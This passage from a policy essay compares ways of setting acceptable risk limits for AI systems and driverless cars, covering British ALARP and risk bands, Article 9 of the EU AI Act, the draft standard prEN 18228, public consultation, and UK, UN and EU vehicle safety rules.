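ALARP alone has no upper limit. A system could kill thousands of people a year and still pass if every further safeguard were extremely expensive. British regulators therefore combine it with bands of risk, which HSE first set out for nuclear power stations in 1988, after the Sizewell B inquiry, and revised in 1992. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the bands to other industries in 2001. The figures below come from the 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The last column applies them to a million people.

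| Boundary | Chance of death for one person in a year | Deaths a year among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, treats a risk between the boundaries as tolerable only if it is also ALARP. If the harms in the example are deaths, and a million members of the public each use the system once a year, 40 deaths a year falls in this middle band. If 100,000 people each use it ten times a year, the same 40 deaths give every user a 1-in-2,500 chance of dying in a year, which is unacceptable. The number of harms per million uses is the same in both cases, so anyone who borrows the bands for AI also needs to know how often the same people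 are exposed.

ONR has a separate measure for accidents that kill 100 people or more. It treats the risk of such an accident at a site as unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, and does not focus on it below 1 in 10 million a year. This is one way to address clustered harms, and a similar measure seems sensible for AI systems whose copies could all fail at once.

ONR's risk framework has no legal status, and the legal duty to reduce risk does not depend on its bands. An operator must reduce even a broadly acceptable risk if it is reasonably practicable to do so, though inspectors will rarely check. An old plant can meet this ALARP duty and still carry an unacceptable risk, meaning one above the framework's upper boundary. ONR then expects the operator to show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and to have a plan for reducing the risk soon. Otherwise,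 inspectors consider closing the plant.

An upper boundary and ALARP each correct the other's worst fault. The boundary stops a provider from justifying a risk of any size by saying it is too expensive to reduce, and ALARP requires the provider to keep reducing risk below the boundary where reasonably practicable. An AI system that takes over an existing task should also be compared with the people who do it now, because the two rules do not show whether refusing the system would leave a greater risk in place.

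It is less clear that the numbers should carry over. ONR says the framework drew on actual industrial data, so its boundaries share a weakness of Starr's method, since workers may not have been content with the risks they ran. HSE said in 1992 that other industries need not use exactly the nuclear limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. But HSE reports that when it consulted the public before issuing the 2001 version, respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how differently companies then used the bands.

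#### The argument over "gross"

Britain is now debating whether the gross disproportion test favours safety too heavily. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) says the nuclear industry has drifted away from keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and into ever longer safety cases and rising costs. It recommends that the law require what is proportionate and drop the gross disproportion test. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces that recommendation to a judge who had called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that never mentions gross disproportion.

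If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of one, the provider in the example could refuse the safeguard for any harm worth less than £200,000. With a factor of ten, it can refuse only if the harm is worth less than £20,000. The Government seems to have chosen a smaller change. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, it will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will survive.

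### As far as possible

The EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, this rule makes cost irrelevant. It suits cases in which one party profits and another is hurt, because the party that profits cannot use cost as a reason not to protect the other.

The weakness of requiring manufacturers to reduce risk "as far as possible" is that they can nearly always do more. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts what happened when officials insisted on the literal reading for medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to the international standard for medical device risk management because it treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A revised European version then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices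 reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop. Some consultants told clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document.

A later definition lets manufacturers stop adding safety measures when another one would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, an electrosurgical tool would be safer at a power too low to cut, but it would be useless to a surgeon. In the invented case, suppose the £2 million safeguard made the AI system so slow that half its uses went back to unaided staff. The AI system would then cause 15 harms and the staff 25, so the total would still be 40. Under this definition, the provider could leave out such a safeguard, but could not leave one out only because it was expensive.

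In practice, certifiers accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider that phrase so vague that it is circular, and think its closest meaning is current good practice in the industry. They point out that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. If industry practice defines what is possible, a commercial decision like this can loosen the legal standard.

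### Article 9 of the AI Act

The same dispute arose over the EU's AI Act. Article 9 of the European Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, until the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system "is judged acceptable". The Commission took this wording from the medical device rules but left out the definition that protects a device's benefits.

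Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the draft unworkable. They argued that providers would not know how much work was enough and would quietly stop at some point without giving a principled reason, which would do little to earn public trust. They preferred a reasonableness standard like the one in negligence law, where courts consider how likely and severe the harm would be, what precautions cost, and how far precautions would spoil a useful activity. For example, no country has a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, even though it would save lives. They did not want cost and risk to count equally, and they suggested ALARP as a compromise because it already favours caution.

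They also took seriously the main objection to reasonableness, which is that it asks a company's engineers to make value judgments that even judges find hard, while the company gains whenever it resolves a doubt in favour of lower costs. A demand to do everything possible at least signals that regulators will not tolerate careless firms. They answered that "as far as possible" hides the value judgment without removing it, and in effect leaves it to standards bodies and large technology companies. This is a persuasive criticism of the draft, but it does not by itself ensure that providers will weigh costs and benefits honestly, and they accepted that regulators and affected people would have to be involved.

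The European Parliament proposed amendments in much the same spirit, and the Act as adopted in 2024 took up only some of them.

| | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Adopted Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
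| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Consulting experts and outsiders | Not mentioned | When relevant | Only in a recital, which is not binding |

Changing "possible" to "technically feasible" is of limited help, because a safeguard that engineers know how to build is technically feasible even if it costs £2 million. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had noted that the new phrase would be practicable only if people read it alongside Parliament's other references to reasonableness, and the final text omits the most important of those. Some flexibility remains, because Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. A provider could argue that both phrases let it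 consider cost.

In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*), Teichmann (2026) goes further and reads ALARP into the adopted text. On this account, a provider must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction it achieves. The duty tightens over time because better techniques make further reductions practicable. Teichmann also matches the Act's tiers to the British bands, with banned uses as unacceptable, high-risk uses as tolerable if ALARP, and minimal-risk uses as broadly acceptable.

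This would be a better rule than the literal one, but it is a doubtful interpretation of the Act. The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" appears nowhere in the Act, and Article 9 never mentions cost. The Commission had already refused to equate a similar phrase with ALARP for medical devices, and the legislators saw the wording "reasonably judged" but left it out. The best support for Teichmann is the EU's general principle of proportionality, which courts use when they interpret any EU law. The match between the Act's tiers and HSE's bands is even weaker, because the bands are based on the chance of death, while the tiers do not measure risk.

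Under the literal reading, the provider in the example must install the £2 million safeguard. Under Teichmann's reading, the provider may refuse if the harms are late payments but not if they are deaths. Either way, someone must still judge the remaining harms acceptable. Article 9 sets no acceptable level of risk and by default leaves that judgment to the provider.

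## Deciding who sets the limit

Article 9 leaves providers to set the limit, but legislatures, sector regulators, standards bodies, deployers or the people affected by errors could set it instead. Each group has different knowledge and a different stake in where the limit is set.

| Who | What it knows | What it stands to gain | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Roughly what voters will accept; little about any one system | Credit for new industries, blame for disasters | Voters and constitutional courts |
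| Sector regulator | How people in its field work, and past accidents | Little from sales; an easier life if it gets on with the industry | Courts, ministers and parliaments |
| Standards body | Engineering practice across many firms | Income from selling standards; members gain if a standard suits their products | The public authority that relies on its standards |
| Provider | The system's design and test results | Sales and lower costs | Regulators, courts and customers |
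| Deployer | How its staff use the system | Savings on staff time | Regulators, courts and people who complain |
| Affected public | What an error costs them | Protection, and any benefit from the service | Usually nobody |

Suppose the provider of the benefit-screening system measures how often the system wrongly flags a valid claim. The agency knows how long an officer takes to clear a flag, and a claimant knows how three weeks without money affects their ability to pay rent. Setting a sensible limit on delays requires all three facts, so whoever sets it will depend on the others for evidence. But the provider and the agency hold most of the evidence, and both gain from a loose limit.

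A legislature has the strongest claim to decide whose interests count, but it works slowly and few of its members can judge an error rate. A sector regulator seems the best choice to set the numerical limit, because it can collect evidence, revise the limit without a new law and defend it in court. However, the regulator may grow too close to the industry that supplies its data, and some uses, such as hiring, have no sector regulator.

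In aviation, the regulator sets the risk limits. For AI, the EU's legislature required residual risk to be "acceptable", the European Commission asked private standards bodies to supply the detail, and those bodies now propose to let each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### The draft standard prEN 18228

The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing harmonised standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Firms may show compliance in other ways, but the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that following the standard can in practice be the only way to do so. The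 same letter notes that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), usually called prEN 18228, is the draft standard meant for Article 9. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It uses Guide 51's definition of acceptable risk, which refers to the current values of society, and has the provider judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. A firm that sells one hiring tool across Europe therefore has to judge what dozens of societies would accept.

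The draft's clauses closely follow the order of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Under that standard, a manufacturer's top management first writes a policy for choosing criteria. The manufacturer applies the criteria to each risk that remains after safeguards, then judges all the remaining risks together. The table applies the corresponding clauses of prEN 18228 to the benefit-screening system, using invented figures.

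| Clause | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2 | Policy for establishing the criteria | Management will start from the officers' own error rate and consult claimants' groups |
| 4.4.2 | Criteria for residual risk | No single fault may delay more than 1 valid claim in 500 |
| 9.3 | Evaluation of residual risk | Five faults each delay 1 valid claim in 1,000, so each one passes |
| 4.4.3 | Criteria for the overall residual risk | All faults together may delay no more than 1 valid claim in 250 |
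| 10 | Evaluation of the overall residual risk | The five faults together delay 1 valid claim in 200, so the system fails |

The overall evaluation is useful because it catches a system whose faults are each tolerable but add up to too much. (The sum assumes that the faults delay different claims.) But the provider chose the 1 in 250 limit. If it had chosen 1 in 100, the same system would have passed, and an inspector who checked only whether the provider had applied its own criteria would have found nothing wrong.

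The word "objective" doesn't prevent this, because a criterion can be clear, documented and easy to check and still be lax. CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and add in a note that severity doesn't have to be a number.

The draft suits AI better than Guide 51 in one respect, because it counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm. According to the longer text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, an interference such as reading somebody's personal information without consent is a harm even if it causes no further damage. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. This implies that the limit for interference with an absolute right is zero. Whether interference with a qualified right is acceptable depends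 partly on its legal justification, which an error rate cannot measure. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the main difficulties of regulating AI by risk arise because the risks concern fundamental rights and values.

The draft includes the affected public mainly through consultation, which a note describes as "useful" for defining acceptability criteria. The people consulted can include "proxies", such as charities or legal representatives who speak for a group the system is likely to affect. Consultation may well improve the criteria, but the provider still makes the decision.

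#### Where the draft stands

JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A 12-week enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment, began on 7 May 2026, according to the Serbian body's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026). Germany's consultation ran later, from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN lists the draft from €173.40, so a claimants' group that wants to read the full text may have to pay for it.

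No result of the vote seems to have been published by early December 2026. iTeh Standards, which sells standards online, lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the Act's high-risk duties begin. That leaves little room for a setback. A related draft standard, on quality management, failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reports. The committee revised it, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists it as published. Even once published, prEN 18228 will have no legal effect until the Commission assesses and cites it.

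### Who writes the standard

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom its members represented. In its reply, the European Commission confirmed much of the second point. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

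The Commission responded to the charge that industry dominates the committee by citing a 2025 survey of its members, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of 195 eligible participants replied. If everyone who didn't reply worked for industry, the combined share of these groups could be as low as 38 per cent. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients. The survey therefore doesn't establish whether industry dominates, and publishing the experts' affiliations would do more to answer the question.

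The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. That argument is fair for deciding how to test a system, but much weaker for deciding how many wrongly delayed claims a household should put up with.

A seat on the committee doesn't give outsiders much power. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event for committee officers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that national bodies cast the votes and that it doesn't have 34 experts to lobby them all. It said its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". The EU gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

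The Commission has more control. Its officials attend meetings as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to cite a finished standard. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can object formally. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review was meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

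### Should the standard contain numbers?

prEN 18228 has to work for every high-risk use, from marking exams to controlling borders, and no single figure could suit all of them. A separate figure for each use would avoid this problem but would need evidence that mostly does not exist. Nobody has records for software that screens benefit claims to match the industrial data behind Britain's nuclear limits, and a number based on guesswork might stay in force long after better evidence showed it to be wrong.

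Many critics also doubt that standards bodies should choose such a figure. The European Ombudsman observed that the AI standards already involve "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and rights protection. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's work questions whether standards bodies or large technology companies have the human rights expertise or the political legitimacy to make such choices. The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, takes a similar position on employment in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, which insists that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights.

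This objection is sound, but it applies even more strongly to the provider. A committee with members from 34 countries at least includes some people who would be harmed by a loose limit. If the committee declines to choose because it lacks a mandate, the choice passes to a company that also lacks one and whose profits depend on the limit.

Leaving the figure open also lets rivals adopt different limits. Suppose one firm allows its screening software to delay 1 valid claim in 10,000, and a competitor allows 1 in 100. If both document their criteria properly, both could follow the standard. The competitor spends less on safeguards and can offer a lower price, so an agency that buys on price will choose the software that delays a hundred times as many valid claims. An authority that objects would then have to argue against a firm that had followed the official standard. (AI companies' own thresholds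 for general-purpose models also differ from one company to the next.)

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and let others verify compliance objectively. A limit that each provider chooses fits those criteria poorly. But a standard should also not interpret legal requirements, and the committee would arguably be doing that if it set a figure for "acceptable" risk.

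The solution is for a public authority to set the figure. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards fall short. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It could start with uses for which good data on human performance exist, set a ceiling for each, and let providers adopt stricter limits. Until then, requiring providers to publish their criteria would at least let buyers and claimants compare them.

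### Asking the public

If acceptable risk depends on society's values, one option is to ask people what those values are. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021) criticised the Commission's original proposal for giving the public no say over what counts as an acceptable residual risk. The adopted Act gives the public little more say, since its reference to consulting outsiders is not binding.

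Surveys can reach many people cheaply. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about 4,000 British adults how beneficial and how worrying they found 17 uses of AI. Nearly nine in ten saw a benefit in using AI to assess the risk of cancer, while about seven in ten were worried about driverless cars. The answers show that people distinguish sharply between uses. But a regulator can't derive a limit from them, because someone can worry about a technology and still accept it if its error rate is low enough.

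A choice experiment comes closer to producing a numerical limit. Researchers show each respondent pairs of imaginary systems that differ in error rate, cost and speed, and ask which one they would allow. From many such choices, they can estimate how many extra errors people would accept to get a decision a week sooner, for example. The method works only if respondents understand the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which many people find hard.

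Deliberative panels give people time to learn. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members. The jurors compared three AI systems in two medical settings and two others, including recruitment. The more accurate systems were harder to explain. Jurors preferred accuracy in the medical settings, but in the others they valued an explanation at least as much, and sometimes more.

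Thirty-six people can't represent a country, and the jurors chose between imaginary systems instead of setting a maximum error rate. Still, after hearing days of evidence, the same people gave different answers for different uses, which supports setting separate limits for each use. It also suggests that an error rate alone may be the wrong kind of limit for hiring, where rejected applicants want to know why. The UK has used workshops to explore similar questions about driving.

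A panel of forty people selected by lot could choose between specific limits for benefit screening. Its members would hear from the provider, case officers and claimants, and would see how many households each limit would leave waiting and what it would cost. The regulator would then set the limit and explain any departure from the panel's choice. This keeps the final decision with a body that people can challenge in court, unlike the panel.

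### What public views cannot settle

The wording of a question can change the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72 per cent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as 400 people dying. Organisers could truthfully tell a panel either that the screening software treats 99 per cent of valid claims correctly or that it wrongly delays about a hundred households a day. They can present both versions, but if people then give inconsistent answers, somebody has to decide which answer to use.

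Majorities can also accept a risk that falls on other people. Suppose a panel approves a limit of 1 wrongly delayed claim in 1,000, and all the errors fall on the 5 per cent of claimants who have a rare disability. Those claimants would then have 1 in 50 of their claims wrongly delayed. A representative panel of 40 would include about two of them. Organisers should probably invite more, but no method of selection determines how much their interests should weigh against everyone else's savings. Discrimination law settles part of that question, however the panel votes.

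AI systems and their harms also cross borders, which makes it harder for national panels to set limits. A system that complies with the AI Act can be sold throughout the EU, so a Danish panel that wanted a stricter limit than a Spanish one could not easily have it applied only in Denmark. If a model helps someone attack computer networks, the victims may live in countries that had no part in setting the limit. A panel with members from every affected country would be fairer, but governments would still have to agree on whose limit applies when the members disagree.

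## Driverless cars: matching a careful and competent driver

In Great Britain, Parliament has set the human baseline for driverless cars, a choice the AI Act leaves to providers. The government must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers are now turning that phrase into a standard an inspector can apply, and so far they have decided not to define it with a number.

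### Which human driver?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the rules for driverless vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three standards they put forward:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
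- overall, safer than the average human driver

As an invented example, suppose that over the same distance average drivers have 100 injury crashes and careful and competent drivers have 60. A driverless car that has 80 meets the third standard, being safer than the average driver, but fails the first, being as safe as a careful and competent one. The second standard depends on who is at fault, which these totals don't show, since other people can crash into even a faultless driver.

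Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that driverless vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In their 2022 report, the Commissions therefore left the choice of standard to ministers and recommended a law requiring ministers to publish one. When the government at the time proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

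The average driver is the easier baseline to measure, because police records and traffic counts cover all drivers. It is also a low baseline, since it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful and competent driver is a better model, but nobody keeps separate crash statistics for such people. A regulator that chooses this higher baseline has to estimate how often such drivers crash or judge the car's driving in some other way.

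The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the higher baseline and added a second aim. The Secretary of State must write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and that British roads become safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet that met the first aim could still miss the second if cheap rides led people to travel much further.

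### Ten principles and no crash rate

The department published its draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, though the Act would have allowed a higher one. It also lists ten principles, most of which describe driving that an examiner could watch. A vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, and respond safely to the emergency services. It should also operate only within the limits it was designed for.

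Two of the principles concern the comparison with human drivers. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This closes a gap in the French GAMAB rule, under which fewer deaths among passengers could make up for more among pedestrians. Under Principle 10, data about human drivers should come from comparable places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a manufacturer could not satisfy it by beating a baseline that includes drunk drivers.

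Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest few per cent of them. The department gives several reasons for refusing. No self-driving fleet operates at scale in Britain, and trials will be too small in the short to medium term to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. A fair benchmark would have to reflect different types of road, but there is little local data and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. The Secretary of State also has to decide before the vehicle has a crash record.

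Regulators can test a vehicle's driving behaviour in advance. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the driving examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

These are good reasons for not requiring a crash rate at authorisation, but they are weaker once the cars are in use. The Act requires the Secretary of State to report every year on how the fleet performs, and by then there will be crashes and miles to count. The draft limit has only a driving assessment before launch. It could add a maximum crash rate that applies once the fleet has driven far enough to measure one.

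Describing how a car should behave also leaves open how much failure to allow. Every driverless car will at some point misread a sign, and an inspector cannot tell from "should comply with road traffic laws" whether one misread sign in 10,000 miles is too many. The department assumes that vehicles which drive like careful people will crash as rarely as careful people do. That is plausible, but a machine can drive smoothly for months and then fail in a way no human would.

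### Would a stricter standard cost lives?

The department argues against a higher standard mainly because it expects delay. It says that nobody has defined driving that is better than careful and competent, and that British requirements stricter than the international ones would slow authorisation. In its view, safer cars would then reach the road later, and people would be hurt in the meantime.

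Whether that is right depends on the length of the delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers seriously injure 1,000 people a year on the journeys that driverless cars could take over. Cars that meet the proposed standard would injure 600, and cars that meet a stricter one would injure 300. Launching now would prevent 4,000 injuries over ten years. Waiting three years for the stricter cars would prevent 4,900 over the same period, and waiting five years would prevent 3,500. The stricter standard prevents more injuries if it delays the launch by less than about four years and three months.

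The department does not estimate the delay or the difference in injuries, so its argument is incomplete. The best defence of the proposed standard is that ministers could allow driverless cars at this level and tighten it later, which would save people in the early years without giving up the larger gain from a stricter standard. Several respondents asked for this kind of regular reassessment. The draft calls its standard a minimum but sets no date for raising it.

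The department received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations, and summarised them in a document also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Critics of the proposed level said it implied that the government accepted today's deaths and injuries, and that the public would reject machines that were only as good as people. Supporters warned that a higher standard would raise costs and drive investment away. One respondent feared that cars would be excessively cautious.

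Public rejection would also cause delay. A survey by DG Cities, a consultancy, found that raising the standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. If that holds in practice, a stricter standard could slow approval but speed up adoption.

### What the public workshops found

The Department for Transport commissioned DG Cities and two other firms to run six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate sessions. The 84 participants heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed driving scenarios. The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) gives their views, before and after the workshops, on whether "careful and competent" is a reasonable benchmark for judging safety.

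| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The sample does not represent the country, and the organisers may have influenced the result by showing participants a chart in which careful and competent driving was the "golden standard", well above the average. They acknowledge that the chart may have won more support than the words alone would have. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than average.

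It is unclear how much higher the standard is. Some participants took it to mean the top 5 per cent of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers already met it. The researchers recommend criteria that equate the benchmark with "the very best drivers". The draft statement describes the standard only as better than average, so the 72.6 per cent may have endorsed a stricter standard than the government proposes.

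Participants supported the choice of behaviours. They described good driving as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and rarely mentioned casualty rates. But the researchers concluded that the benchmark has to be measurable, and recommended that the department define outcome measures as well. Nobody wanted companies to set the standard. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

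The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the department's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). No final statement or summary of responses seems to have appeared by early December. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter to Parliament's Transport Committee.

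### The UN rules

The international rules that Britain wants to match use the same human baseline. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes what the January draft would require manufacturers to do.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures for handling risk from the first design until after the cars are on the road. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its system is free of "unreasonable risk", and support it with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. It must state the system's operating conditions, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. After launch, it must monitor the cars, investigate safety incidents and report them to the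 authorities. Each car must record safety data that investigators can retrieve.

The rules contain few numbers. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a representative of Japan, which co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. The draft says the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no manufacturer can promise that for every mile, so in practice the limit has to be "unreasonable risk".

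The UN text requires driverless cars, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the British consultation paper. The details depend on guidance that officials are still writing. The European Commission and its research centre proposed in May that the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies that level of safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed a test for whether a problem that appears in service is an unreasonable risk. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the test is circular, because a problem qualifies if its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk". At a meeting from 7 to 11 December, the working group was due to discuss how to assess competent and careful driving.

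The firm that wants to sell the product would propose how to measure acceptable risk, as in the draft European standard for AI risk management. But where vehicles need approval before sale, an authority examines the manufacturer's argument and can demand more tests, whereas many providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act assess themselves.

The version of the rules that leads to binding approvals takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them in "roughly one month".

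Countries in that agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. They voted for the same rules, but each country decides how much of them to adopt into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text.

### The EU's figure: one death in ten million hours

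The European Union had already tried a number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. It defines unreasonable risk as a level of overall risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". That is clearer than the UN phrase, since it names something to compare with. A technical annex in the 2022 text then suggests an acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, derived from accident data for European cars, buses and lorries. (The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.)

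This figure is less binding than aviation's ceilings. The annex calls it indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result poses no unreasonable risk. But a manufacturer that argues for a rate of two deaths in ten million hours still has to explain why.

Ten million hours of driving is 200 million miles for a city shuttle averaging 20 miles an hour and 600 million for a motorway coach averaging 60, so a limit per hour allows the shuttle three times as many deaths per mile. The limit covers only deaths. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) commented on the draft that the minimum safety level should also take account of serious injuries and become stricter over time.

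The British objection to numbers is partly right here. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has driven more miles without a human at the wheel than any fleet in Britain will for years. At 20 miles an hour, its 270 million miles would take 13.5 million hours, and a fleet exactly at the EU's limit would cause one or two deaths in that time. That is too few to distinguish a fleet that meets the limit from one that is twice as dangerous, so proving a fatality rate would take far more driving. Injury rates could be measured much sooner because injuries are more common.

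### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The British consultation paper relies on older figures from Waymo's researchers, who found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles to January 2025.

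To make these comparisons, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the US road safety regulator, whoever was to blame, and divides them by the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the areas where it operates. It then adjusts this rate to account for minor crashes that people never report to the police, and because its cars spend more time in some parts of a city than in others.

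That last choice makes the result harder to manipulate, because nobody has to decide who was at fault. Insurance claims give a partial check, since they depend more on liability. Research on claims over 25.3 million miles, which also used Waymo's data, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for drivers overall.

The most serious objection for a British regulator is that Waymo's human baseline includes all drivers, not just careful and competent ones. The Department for Transport accepts this, and concludes only that current fleets seem to do better than the average driver. But the gap is wide enough to be relevant to careful drivers too. Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that average drivers have over the same distance, so they would fall short of the careful and competent standard only if such drivers had fewer than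 18.

That seems unlikely. In 2020, human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in Great Britain. A driver who avoided all of these would still have about 12 of every 100 collisions, and careful drivers would have more than that because they still make mistakes. The comparison is only a rough check, because it mixes two countries and two kinds of crash.

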